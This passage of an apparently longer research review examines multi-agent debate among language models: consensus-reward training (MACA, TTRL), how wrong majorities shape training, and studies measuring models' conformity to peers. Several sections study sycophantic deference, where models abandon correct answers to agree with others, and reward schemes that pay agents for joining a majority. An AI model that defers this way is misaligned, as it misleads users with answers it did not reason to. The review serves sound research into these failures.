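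| Training | Vote after debate | One copy alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 22.9% |
| Imitation | 34.1% | 23.2% |
| GRPO | 45.9% | 29.7% |
| KTO | 53.9% | 39.4% |
| DPO | 59.7% | 46.0% |

Other models gained less. DPO raised Phi-4B's accuracy on MATH from 44.4% to 46.7% in debate, but left it at 34.6% when the model answered alone. GRPO worked better for Phi-4B.

Samanta and colleagues describe the model's gains when answering alone as a sign that it has internalised the debate, so one copy can now do what used to take a group. In MACA, the trained Llama-8B alone does better than the untrained group did after debating, so it has learned to do more than reproduce the group's answers. Srivastava, Bi and colleagues have a similar aim in *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*. They also train a single model on records of debates without an answer key, and they prompt the debating agents to criticise and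 refine their reasoning.

The tables don't give an exact gain from debate because the vote before debate appears only in a chart. Comparing training with and without the peers' solutions in the DPO prompts is more informative about how agents use their peers. The following results are for Llama-8B on MATH.

| Peers' solutions in training | First answers | Second-turn answers | Final vote |
|---|---|---|---|
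| No | 49.9% | 51.5% | 57.2% |
| Yes | 46.4% | 57.8% | 60.8% |

Agents trained with peers' solutions improved by 11.4 points after reading their peers, while agents trained without them improved by 1.6. The first group had clearly learned to use what they read. Across all eight pairings of model and dataset, the average improvement was 6.2 points with peers' solutions in training and 3.4 without, but the final vote was only about one point better with them. Agents that adopted the majority answer would produce this pattern. Phi-4B on MATH was an exception, since its answers got slightly worse after it read its peers.

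### The effect of short responses

To reduce the computation their experiments needed, Samanta and colleagues limited responses to 256 tokens, fewer than 200 English words, and stored the models' weights in 4 bits each, a form of compression called quantisation that can reduce accuracy somewhat. A response cut off before its final answer counts as wrong, which happened to Qwen-2B on 82.8% of MATH problems before training. Low starting scores therefore partly reflect long-winded answers, and a model could improve a great deal by learning to be brief. Training on the consensus label rewards brevity, because a response without an answer can't match the majority.

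In an appendix, Samanta and colleagues retested three of the trained models with a 2,048-token limit, which no response reached. The figures are accuracy before and after training.

| Model and test set | 256 tokens, 4-bit | 2,048 tokens, 4-bit | 2,048 tokens, full precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B, MATH | 11.6% → 26.8% | 38.9% → 45.2% | 48.2% → 54.4% |
| Qwen-2B, GSM8K | 25.9% → 52.7% | 48.9% → 71.3% | 50.8% → 75.5% |
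| Llama-3B, MathQA | 29.1% → 45.8% | 45.8% → 60.8% | 45.1% → 60.9% |

The gains on GSM8K and MathQA hardly change, so MACA taught those models more than how to be brief. On MATH, the gain falls from 15.2 points to 6.2. Quantisation also affects the MATH results, since full precision adds more than 9 points to the untrained model's score. There are no corresponding figures for Llama-8B, whose rise from 32.8% to 59.7% is the paper's headline result on MATH.

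A smaller change in the token limit had a large effect on Llama-3B's gains. After training on all three math datasets, the model gained 21.2 points on MATH and 10.8 on GSM8K when responses were limited to 256 tokens. With a limit of 512 tokens, it gained 6.4 points on MATH and lost 0.2 on GSM8K.

Samanta and colleagues estimate that 69% to 100% of the improvement comes from better reasoning and the rest from finishing within the limit. They attribute none of Qwen-2B's improvement on MATH to finishing, which is hard to reconcile with their own results. Doubling the limit raised the untrained model's score from 10.4% to 32.8%, while training under the original limit raised it only to 22.6%.

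### Debate against an ordinary vote

A model can be rewarded for consensus without a debate. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model answers a question many times independently and earns a reward for matching its most common answer. Self-consistency preference optimisation (ScPO), from Prasad and colleagues, uses the same kind of vote to choose pairs for preference training. Both methods train a model for self-consistency, the tendency to give the same answer on repeated attempts.

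Samanta and colleagues compared MACA with simplified versions of both. The next table gives the change in standalone accuracy, in percentage points.

| Test set and training | Qwen-2B | Llama-3B | Phi-4B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, first vote with GRPO (as in TTRL) | +18.0 | +5.3 | +6.1 | +7.5 |
| MATH, first vote with DPO (as in ScPO) | +2.3 | +3.4 | +0.1 | +3.7 |
| MATH, debate with DPO (MACA) | +16.7 | +12.5 | +6.9 | +17.1 |
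| GSM8K, first vote with GRPO | +24.5 | −22.3 | +4.8 | −13.5 |
| GSM8K, first vote with DPO | +15.9 | +1.6 | +5.9 | +12.9 |
| GSM8K, debate with DPO | +23.8 | +3.7 | +7.3 | +18.2 |

The fairest comparison is between the two DPO versions, and the debate version scores higher in all eight cases, by an average of 7.6 points. It uses different labels, trains on different responses and includes peers' solutions in the prompt. Peers' solutions made little difference to first answers in the earlier comparison, so the advantage probably comes from the labels or the responses. Second-turn responses may simply be tidier training examples.

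Before training, Llama-8B scores 36.0% on MATH in this comparison but 22.9% in the main results. Samanta and colleagues don't explain the difference. The model's standalone gain from training is 17.1 points in this comparison and 23.1 points in the main results.

### When the majority is wrong

Two questions from the MACA paper show what the reward does. In the first, a shop takes 20% off an $80 jacket and $50 trousers, and the right total is $104. All three agents in the actual debate ended on $104, but suppose one had kept its first answer of $156, which it got by adding the discount instead of subtracting it.

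The second question is about a flight at 8 p.m. The travellers need to check in two hours early, drive for 45 minutes and spend 15 minutes parking, so they must leave home by 5 p.m. The final answers in this example are the real ones.

| | Discount | Flight |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | $104 | 5 p.m. |
| Final answers | $104, $104, $156 | 9 p.m., 9 p.m., 5 p.m. |
| Preferred by MACA | $104 | 9 p.m. |
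| Rejected by MACA | $156 | 5 p.m. |

The rule is the same in both columns. In the second, it favours leaving home an hour after the plane has taken off.

One of the agents whose final answer was 9 p.m. had first answered 7 p.m. It had correctly worked out that the travellers should reach the airport by 6 p.m., but abandoned that step after reading a peer's worse solution. The agent that answered 5 p.m. pointed out that the others were adding travel time to the departure time when they should have worked backwards. If this debate enters the training set, DPO makes the bad switch to 9 p.m. more likely and the correct objection less likely.

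GRPO has the same problem. Suppose six of eight new responses give the wrong answer, 9 p.m., and two give the right one, 5 p.m. The mean consensus reward is 0.75, and MACA's version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so each wrong response gets an advantage of +0.25 and each right one gets −0.75. A verifiable reward would reverse the signs.

Rewarding agreement with the majority also gives an agent a reason to defer to its peers. If two peers agree, the agent can almost guarantee itself a place in the majority by joining them, whether or not they are right. With a verifiable reward, joining them earns the reward only if they are right.

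Collecting more votes doesn't solve this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error in a majority label. A small sample may happen to miss the model's most common answer, and that error shrinks quickly as the sample grows. But the model's most common answer may also be wrong. If a model gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, a majority vote is wrong 65% of the time with three samples, 79% with 15, and about 98% with 101. The size of the majority doesn't reveal the error either, because a wrong answer can win by as large a margin as a right one.

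### How well agreement tracks accuracy

Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that MACA could amplify a model's existing biases. They reply mainly that agreement is a good guide to correctness. In 742 debates with three responses each, majority responses were right 68.0% of the time and minority responses 28.1%. Choosing responses by the model's own confidence separated right from wrong less well, with corresponding rates of 51.5% and 33.2%. But more than a quarter of the responses that MACA would discourage were correct.

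Their second piece of evidence is a comparison of consensus labels with true labels. After DPO training on MATH, Llama-8B scored 61.8% after debate if it had learned from true labels and 60.8% if it had learned from consensus labels. Alone, it scored 45.1% and 46.4% respectively. Wrong majorities therefore did little damage to average accuracy in this set-up. However, both kinds of label favour responses that finish within 256 tokens in the required format. If much of the gain comes from learning to do that, the two kinds of label would give similar scores even if many consensus labels were wrong.

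Accuracy also rose on subjects the models had not trained on, but some of these gains are better evidence of improvement than others. On SVAMP, which contains arithmetic word problems, Qwen-2B went from 48.3% to 76.0%, and most of that gain remained with 512 tokens. On CommonsenseQA, it went from 3.8% to 63.4%, but 38 points of the gain came from putting right answers in the required format. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions with four options each, so guessing should score 25%. Qwen-2B scored 0.5% before training and 16.7% after. With 512 tokens, both Qwen-2B and Llama-3B reached 23.7% after training. These scores are still below chance, so they show that the models learned to produce an answer, but not that they got better at science.

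None of this shows what happens on questions where the majority starts out wrong. Suppose that a model's majority answer is right on 300 questions and wrong on 200. Training raises the share of correct responses from 70% to 90% on the first group and lowers it from 20% to 10% on the second. Overall accuracy rises from 50% to 58%, although the model now gives the right answer half as often wherever its majority was wrong. (These numbers are invented.)

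To test for this, Samanta and colleagues could separate the test questions the untrained majority got right from those it got wrong and report each group's results. For the questions it got wrong, it would be useful to know how often the majority becomes right, how common the wrong answer becomes, and how often a correct dissenter keeps its answer after reading the others. Qwen-2B's debates on GSM8K show why this breakdown is needed. Unanimous agreement rose from 13.4% to 43.4% of questions, while the accuracy of the vote rose only from 49.6% to 58.5%. Some of the new agreement must be on questions the vote already got right, and some may be on wrong answers.

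*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tests a version of TTRL that checks each majority label against the answer key and gives the question no weight if the label is wrong. Making the same change to MACA would isolate the effect of wrong majorities more directly than replacing every label with the true one.

### Do models become confidently wrong?

Training a model on the majority vote among its own answers can make a wrong answer more likely. If a wrong answer has a probability of 60%, it wins a vote among three samples 65% of the time. If training then raises its probability to 70%, it wins the next vote 78% of the time. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says this loop makes the label "even more confidently wrong", and reports that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply as problems get harder. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) calls the result lock-in,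 and notes that rewards based on a model's own confidence or consistency reinforce the outputs it already favors.

Results from actual training are mixed. Wang and colleagues ran TTRL on 30 combinations of model and test set, and accuracy rose in 23, fell in four and collapsed in the other three before training ended. In the worst completed run, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 39.5% to 10.9% on the mathematical part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on all six test sets. Wang and colleagues attribute some of the failures they examined to repeated reinforcement of wrong majorities. A fall in accuracy alone doesn't show that a model has become confident in wrong answers, because it could also have stopped giving usable ones.

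The loop has fewer chances to build up in MACA than in TTRL. TTRL takes a new vote at every step, while MACA collects a set of debates and trains on it before holding new ones. Over three such cycles, Llama-8B's vote was correct on 58.2%, 60.4% and 59.8% of MATH problems, with no sign of collapse.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) come closest to providing the missing breakdown in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions, once with majority labels and once with true labels. Before this training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, none of which were used in training. After 20 steps of training on majority labels, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. Only 4.4% of the majority answers that had been right became wrong.

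Wilson and colleagues' explanation is that a wrong label has little influence on its own question. Each update combines 256 questions, and they measured a question's own contribution at less than 1% of the change in its output. The effect of wrong labels depends on whether the errors from different questions push the model in the same direction. When the researchers flipped 20% of the true labels at random, the expected update still pointed in the right direction. Flipping the same share according to response length reduced the cosine between the expected update and the correct one to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The errors in majority labels behaved like the random flips.

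This helps to explain why consensus labels can do nearly as well as true ones, but Wilson and colleagues also found a drawback. On all of MATH-500, majority labels raised the accuracy of single answers by 23.7 points and true labels raised it by 26.2. The accuracy of a vote among 64 answers rose by 2.6 points with majority labels and 9.9 with true labels. With majority labels, the model mostly learned to give its existing majority answer more reliably. The gap between its consensus reward and its real accuracy also grew from 9 to 15 points during training, as more of its reward came from wrong answers. In the run with true labels, the gap stayed at 9 or 10 points.

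These experiments used independent votes, and training on majority answers may be riskier in debate. Wilson and colleagues expect self-made labels to fail where errors are shared across questions. The mistakes that lead to a wrong sum on one problem and a wrong departure time on another have little in common. But if the model reads its peers' answers before it responds, training on a wrong majority answer also rewards it for joining them, which is the same behaviour on every question. These errors would add up instead of cancelling. Neither group of researchers has tested this, and average accuracy could keep rising while it happened, because the majority is usually right.

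## How models without debate training respond to peers

Many models may already tend to join the majority, and rewarding them for it would strengthen that habit. Five studies measured how models without debate training respond to peers. All five used benchmarks with known answers, and none observed multi-agent systems in real use. The models date from 2023 to 2025, so newer ones may respond differently.

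A model may change its answer because it defers to its peers, because it reasonably updates on their responses, or because its answers are unstable and it would have changed this one anyway. The five studies differ in how well they can distinguish these causes.

### Peers who give answers without reasons

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, adapted a 1950s experiment on human conformity by the psychologist Solomon Asch. Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. In the 2025 version, called BenchForm, a language model answers after six scripted peers. Each peer states a choice, with a phrase such as "I'm going with", but gives no reasons.

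BenchForm has 3,299 multiple-choice questions on logic and language. Weng and colleagues tested 11 models in five settings:

1. The model answers alone.
2. All six peers give the right answer.
3. All six peers give the same wrong answer.
4. In the trust setting, the peers answer five earlier questions correctly and then all give a wrong answer to the current one.
5. In the doubt setting, the peers get the earlier questions wrong and the current one right.

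Nobody tells the model which of the earlier answers were right. The next table covers the questions each model got right alone and gives the percentage it got wrong in the last three settings.

| Model | Wrong peers | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7 | 28.4 | 66.1 |
| GPT-4o | 24.4 | 37.9 | 26.6 |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7 | 44.4 | 69.9 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0 | 15.3 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
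| Average | 23.5 | 31.3 | 47.2 |

Weng and colleagues call all of these conformity rates, but the doubt column measures how often a model moves away from its peers. In that setting, the peers end on the right answer, which the model also gave when it was alone, and the column counts the cases where the model then gets the question wrong.

Some of the changes in the trust and doubt settings could be reasonable. A group that has been right five times in a row deserves more trust, and support from a group that has always been wrong counts against an answer. This might explain why Qwen2-72B's error rate rose from about 30% to 39.9% when one of the six peers in the trust setting gave the right answer. That peer had been wrong in every earlier round, so its support may have made the right answer look worse. However, the experiment has no setting with an uninformative history, so the longer prompt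 alone could account for some of the errors.

The column for wrong peers is the cleanest measure of conformity, but BenchForm has no condition in which the model answers again without peers. This matters a great deal for Llama3-70B, because much of what looks like conformity in this model is probably instability. In the doubt setting, its accuracy fell by 44.7 points and it lost 69.9% of its right answers, so it must get at least 64% of the questions right alone (44.7 ÷ 0.699). With wrong peers it lost 14.7% of its right answers, which means at least 9 answers in 100 went from right to wrong. Its overall accuracy changed by only 2.2 points, so at least 7 in 100 must have gone from wrong to right, although every peer was wrong. Gemma2-27B's accuracy changed by 22.8 points with wrong peers, which is much harder to explain by instability.

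The clearest case of a model coming very close to copying its peers is Qwen2-7B, a small model. It corrected 98.7% of its wrong answers when the peers were right, and gave up 95.3% of its right ones when they were wrong. Larger models in the same family were more independent. The share of right answers kept in both the trust and doubt settings rose from 19.6% for Qwen2-7B to 57.6% for Qwen2-72B.

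Weng and colleagues also asked two models to explain 514 of their changed answers. Llama3-70B reported that its peers had influenced it in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B in only 7 of 260. These explanations are weak evidence either way. A model that tends to agree with people may also agree that it conformed when asked what it thinks of the others' answers, and a denial could be correct if the original answer was unstable.

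### Debates that end worse than they began

The scripted peers in BenchForm give no reasons for their answers, so it can't show how agents respond to each other's rationales. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) ran real debates among groups of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They used Du and colleagues' procedure, with two rounds of revision, on five samples of 100 questions from each of three benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini was the strongest model and Mistral-7B by far the weakest. The table gives the accuracy of the vote before and after debate for four of the ten groups.

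| Group | Common-sense questions | MMLU (general knowledge) | Grade-school word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |

Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and benchmark, including all ten on common-sense questions. Two Llama agents with one Mistral agent lost about 7 to 8 points on every benchmark, even though Llama, the stronger model, was in the majority. The losses for two GPT agents with one Mistral agent were within the margin of error.

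Following the majority can't explain most cases where a correct vote becomes wrong, because it leaves the vote unchanged. Unless the three agents' first answers all differed, a correct vote can become wrong only if an agent in the correct majority changes its answer.

Wynn and colleagues also counted how individual answers changed. Most wrong answers stayed wrong, and more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it, and less likely as more agents agreed with it. Wynn and colleagues attribute this pattern to social influence, which is plausible, but a reasonable agent would also have more doubt about an answer nobody else reached. Unstable answers could produce the same pattern, since right answers that no peer shares tend to come from hard questions, where a model's answers vary more anyway. The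 experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no condition in which agents revised their answers without seeing their peers' responses.

They tried one intervention, a new prompt that told each agent it would receive a payoff for a correct answer and that its goal was to maximise this payoff. Harmful changes didn't become significantly rarer, and in many cases they became more common. This counts against the idea that the agents could already work out the right answer and only lacked an incentive to give it, but it's also possible that a promised payoff has little effect on a language model.

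### Agreeable and stubborn debaters

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, tried to measure deference more directly. They define a sycophantic agent as one that agrees with others excessively, putting harmony ahead of its job in the debate. A debater's job is to hold an accurate position under disagreement, and a judge's is to assess the arguments independently. They use three measures:

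- The disagreement collapse rate covers questions on which the agents first disagree and at least one of them is right. It is the share of these questions on which they don't all end up right.
- The negative agreement rate is how often an agent abandons a right answer during a disagreement.
- The sycophancy score is a rating from 0 to 100 by another model, GPT-5-mini, of how far an agent echoes the others instead of reasoning for itself.

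The collapse rate also counts debates in which no agent gives way, such as when one agent is right, the other is wrong and both keep their answers. With three agents, a debate counts as collapsed even if the final vote is two to one for the right answer. The rate therefore measures how often the agents fail to agree unanimously on the right answer, which stubbornness can cause as easily as agreeableness.

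The experiments used Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B in five-round debates. With two Qwen debaters on CommonsenseQA, 81.7% of the relevant disagreements collapsed, and accuracy was 83.6%, compared with 85.5% for one model. Adding a judge raised accuracy to 86.7% and lowered the collapse rate to 41.3%. Part of that drop follows from the definition, because a judge has to pick an answer and can't leave a disagreement unresolved. On MMLU-Pro, a harder general-knowledge test, three Qwen debaters without a judge scored 72.1%, compared with 66.5% for one model. But Yao and colleagues compared debate with a single answer, so the gain could come from having three votes.

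Across the CommonsenseQA experiments, the negative agreement rate and the sycophancy score were strongly correlated (r = 0.90). Yao and colleagues conclude that agents who abandon right answers usually do so through superficial agreement. But the two measures overlap, because GPT-5-mini was prompted to look for responses that changed to match other agents when it scored sycophancy. An agent that changes its answer more often is therefore likely to score higher. Agents also had at most 100 words to explain themselves, which left little room to show independent reasoning.

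Their more informative experiment changed how agreeable the agents were. Eight system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, ranged from a "troublemaker", who reasons independently and is willing to disagree, to a "peacemaker", who puts harmony first even at the cost of accuracy. Yao and colleagues tried every combination of these levels:

- Two Qwen debaters scored between 82.0% and 83.9% on CommonsenseQA, and did worst when both were peacemakers.
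- A Qwen and a Llama debater scored between 79.0% and 82.1% on the same questions, and did best when both were troublemakers.
- The largest difference between the best and worst combinations was 5.9 points, for a Llama and a Qwen debater on MMLU-Pro.

In most set-ups, the best combination mixed peacemakers with troublemakers, and Yao and colleagues recommend such mixtures. The evidence for that advice is weaker than the evidence that very agreeable groups do badly. The best of 45 or 81 combinations will look good partly by luck, and for two Qwen debaters the best combination beat the version with no special instructions by only about a quarter of a point. Changing the judge's instructions made little difference. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy stayed at roughly 86% to 87% whether the judge was agreeable or stubborn.

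The researchers used instructions to set how agreeable the agents were, so the results are good evidence that agreeableness can cause debates to fail. They don't establish that agreeableness is why agents fail without such instructions. The published comparisons also don't include an agent that reconsiders its answer without seeing its peers' responses.

### Debate against reconsidering alone

In *The Cost of Consensus*, two researchers at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia added this comparison. They gave teams of ten copies of one model a question, let each agent answer and then revise twice, and took a vote. The revisions happened under one of three conditions:

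- In debate, each agent read nine peers' answers, stated confidence and shortened rationales.
- In self-correction, each agent saw its own previous answer and a revision prompt of the same form, but no peers.
- In the noise condition, each agent read rationales for unrelated problems. This tests whether extra text in the prompt is enough to change the results.

The debate prompt warned agents that their peers might be wrong. GSM-Hard consists of grade-school word problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard contains difficult questions in subjects such as physics and accounting.

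| Test set | Model | Debate | Self-correction | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| | Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| | Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

Self-correction beat debate in all six rows while using about 30% to 45% as many tokens. The differences for Llama could be due to chance. Every row except Qwen on GSM-Hard, which has 1,017 questions, used three runs with 100 questions. One of the larger gaps reversed when the researchers made Qwen's sampling more random, with debate scoring 61.7% on MMLU-Hard and self-correction 60.0%.

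They attribute the failures of debate to three causes. One is "sycophantic conformity", which they report at rates of up to 85.5%. They describe the rate as the chance that an agent abandons its own reasoning for the most common peer answer. However, notes to some of their tables define it as the share of all agents whose answer matches the most common one, whether or not they changed it. Under that definition, an agent that was right all along and agrees with its peers counts as sycophantic, which can make the rate misleading. In the last round on GSM-Hard, the reasoning model Qwen3-8B-think changed only 3.6% of its answers, but its rate was 96.5%.

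Comparing how often agents agree with and without contact is more useful. On GSM-Hard, 73.0% of Qwen agents gave their team's most common answer after self-correction, without seeing one another's work. After debate, 83.5% did. For Llama, agreement rose from 46.5% to 67.6%. Reading peers' work therefore increases agreement by about 10 percentage points for Qwen and 21 for Llama, much less than one might infer from the headline rates.

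"Contextual fragility" means that a longer prompt disrupts reasoning that was correct. In the debates on GSM-Hard, Ministral agents abandoned right answers 70.0% of the time. Agreement within the team was lower after debate than after self-correction, so the agents were not simply joining a majority. Unrelated rationales also hurt Ministral, and account for 17 of the 28 points by which debate fell short of self-correction. Qwen's losses on the same problems seem to come mostly from instability. Its agents lost right answers 6.9% of the time with peers, 6.2% alone and 7.1% with unrelated text. Without these controls, researchers would have attributed nearly all of those losses to peers.

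The researchers call the last cause "consensus collapse", in which at least one agent has the right answer but the vote picks a wrong one. This happened on up to 32.3% of questions after debate. But on MMLU-Hard it was more common after self-correction than after debate (41.7% against 24.3% for Llama), so peer influence can't be the main reason for it. Ten agents guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer 94% of the time.

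A different count is better evidence that debate made teams abandon correct answers. On GSM-Hard, Ministral's self-correcting team was right and its debating team was wrong in 100 cases. In 56 of them, most of the debating agents had started with the right answer.

The researchers also varied how many peers each Qwen agent could see.

| | No peers | Two peers | Four peers | Nine peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
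| GSM-Hard, accuracy | 61.0% | 59.7% | 56.7% | 58.8% |
| GSM-Hard, agreement | 73.0% | 78.4% | 82.1% | 83.5% |
| MMLU-Hard, accuracy | 66.7% | 60.7% | 59.7% | 60.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, agreement | 81.0% | 81.6% | 85.4% | 90.1% |

Agreement rose steadily with the number of peers, but accuracy didn't fall steadily. On MMLU-Hard, the full drop in accuracy occurred with just two peers, even though the agents agreed barely more than they did with no peers. If conformity were the only problem, agreement and accuracy should have changed together.

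Debate did better than self-correction in some tests. The reasoning model scored 90.0% on MMLU-Hard after debate and 87.0% after self-correction. A mixed team of Llama and Ministral agents scored 62.0% on GSM-Hard after debate and 50.0% after self-correction, although the same team did worse with debate on MMLU-Hard. Each of these tests used only 100 questions.

Of the debate studies here, this one can best distinguish the effect of peers from instability. It can't show whether agents respond to their peers' reasons or only to their answers, because every debating agent saw both. Matched experiments can separate the two by comparing agents that reconsider alone, agents that see only their peers' answers, and agents that see full rationales.

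### Stubborn and easily swayed

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* that the same models can be too attached to a first answer and too sensitive to opposition. A model that gives way to its peers too easily therefore doesn't necessarily lack confidence in its own answers.

The main experiment asks a model for the latitude of a city and gives it two options. After the model answers, a second prompt describes another model's advice and that model's stated accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The adviser doesn't exist, so the researchers can make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They also either show the model its own first answer or replace it with "xx". Gemma 3 12B, the main model tested, answered 2,000 questions in all 36 combinations of these conditions.

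Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time on average when its first answer was hidden, and 13.1% of the time when that answer was shown. Showing the model an answer as its own made it more likely to repeat it, which Kumaran and colleagues compare to people's bias towards choices they have already made.

Trials in which the first answer was hidden and the adviser gave no answer measured instability, since any change in them came from random sampling or the wording of the prompt. When the first answer was shown, Gemma changed its answer only if the adviser disagreed. The 13.1% average therefore came entirely from the third of trials with opposing advice, where the rate must have been about 39%.

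A rate of 39% isn't necessarily too high, because some of the advisers were supposedly more accurate than Gemma. To decide how far a model should move, Kumaran and colleagues used Bayes' rule. If the model gives its own answer a probability p and an adviser with accuracy a chooses the other option, its new belief in its own answer should be

new belief = p(1 − a) ÷ [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

The model's confidence in its answer, p, was estimated from the probabilities it assigned to the two options, adjusted to match its real accuracy. Suppose p is 0.8 and the adviser is right 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, opposing advice should lower the model's confidence to 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or about 0.63, so it should keep its answer. Supporting advice should raise its confidence to about 0.90. Under this rule, a model should switch answers only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than p.

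Opposing advice should therefore have a larger effect in this example (17 points) than supporting advice (10 points). Kumaran and colleagues report that the models gave opposing advice even more weight, relative to supporting advice, than Bayes' rule allows. Part of this could still be reasonable, because the formula treats the two models' mistakes as independent, while the prompt describes the adviser as having learned from exactly the same dataset. If the models share mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

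This is the only one of the five studies that compares a model's response with an explicit standard of reasonable updating, but its setting is very simple. The model has one adviser, with a stated accuracy, who gives no rationale.

BenchForm's models read their peers' choices without an earlier answer of their own in view, whereas debating agents usually have one. If other models also keep their answers more often when they can see them, as Gemma does, BenchForm may overstate how often agents in a debate would give up a right answer. The same tendency would make wrong answers harder to correct, which is one possible reason most of the wrong answers in Wynn and colleagues' debates stayed wrong.

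## Experiments that separate error correction from deference

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had each agent reconsider the same first answer under three conditions: alone, after seeing only its peers' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning. The paper appeared in June 2026, and a later revision dropped one of its main conclusions.

### Three second turns from one first answer

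Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and disagreed on 1,048 of them. Second-turn data exist for 1,040 of these, which gives 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each condition used a separate call to the model, so one second turn could not influence another. Every prompt used the same words to ask the agent to reconsider, and none mentioned a majority or how reliable the peers were.

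Hao and colleagues put each pair in one of five groups:

| Response pattern | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Changes when reconsidering alone | 1,923 |
| Stable alone, but adopts a peer's answer after seeing answers only | 960 |
| Stable in both cases, but adopts a peer's answer after seeing reasoning | 487 |
| Other changes | 143 |
| No change in any condition | 1,687 |

When agents reconsidered alone, 37.0% of answers changed (1,923 of 5,200). The 960 pairs in the second row meet the definition of strict conformity, because the agent kept its answer when reconsidering alone but switched to a peer's answer when it saw only answers. They make up 29.3% of the 3,277 pairs that were stable alone. Without the first condition, the experiment would have shown that 46.9% of answers changed after agents saw their peers' answers, but not that more than half of those agents also changed their answers when they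 reconsidered alone.

These rates apply to questions on which copies of GPT-4o disagree, where its answers are presumably least stable. The rates also depend on the prompt's wording. On all 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, a hard subset of GPQA, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider.

Other models behaved very differently. On MMLU-Pro questions where copies of the same model disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers without seeing its peers' answers, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8% when it saw its peers' answers, so seeing them may have made it more stable.

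Strict conformity can still include some random answer changes, because each agent reconsiders alone only once. Suppose an agent changes its answer 30% of the time whatever it sees. It has a 70% chance of keeping its answer when alone, which passes the control, and then a 30% chance of changing it after seeing its peers' responses. If the new answer matches a peer's, the agent counts as conforming. The control can also miss real peer influence, because it excludes agents that happened to change when alone. Having every agent reconsider alone twice would show how often an agent that kept its answer the first time changes it the second time.

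Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, used similar controls with seven different models that judged whether computer programs were correct. The models initially agreed unanimously on 43.2% of programs. Unanimous agreement rose to 83.6% when they took a second look without peers, to about 90% when they saw their peers' verdicts without reasons, and to about 94% after one round of debate. These figures cover 280 of the 600 programs, mostly easier ones, because some models' responses to the rest contained no readable verdict.

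In the debate, 96.3% of changed verdicts moved towards the majority. This is weaker evidence of influence than it sounds, because there were only two possible verdicts, so a model that left the minority for any reason joined the majority. Shu also showed the models random verdicts, and 89.5% of changes moved towards the random majority. But each random verdict had an 82% chance of being "correct", so the majority verdict was "correct" about 99% of the time. Models that simply became more lenient on a second look would produce much the same figure.

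### Counting only the changes that could happen

Of GPT-4o's 960 cases of strict conformity, 349 changed a wrong answer to a right one, 295 changed a right answer to a wrong one, and 316 changed one wrong answer to another. The earlier version of the paper called conformity "predominantly harmful" and reported 63.6% of the changes as right-to-wrong. That figure equals (295 + 316) ÷ 960, so it seems to have included changes between wrong answers, which don't affect accuracy. The revised version counts them separately.

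Comparing 349 with 295 is also misleading, because agents had different numbers of opportunities for harmful and beneficial changes. An agent can make a harmful change only if its first answer was right, and it can correct itself by adopting a peer's answer only if its first answer was wrong and at least one peer was right. Of the 3,277 stable pairs, 1,466 started right and 1,811 started wrong. No peer had the right answer in 891 of the wrong cases, which leaves 920 opportunities for correction.

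harmful adoption rate = 295 ÷ 1,466 = 20.1%

beneficial adoption rate = 349 ÷ 920 = 37.9%

Dividing the 349 corrections by all 1,811 wrong answers would give 19.3%, and the agents would seem equally likely to make either kind of change.

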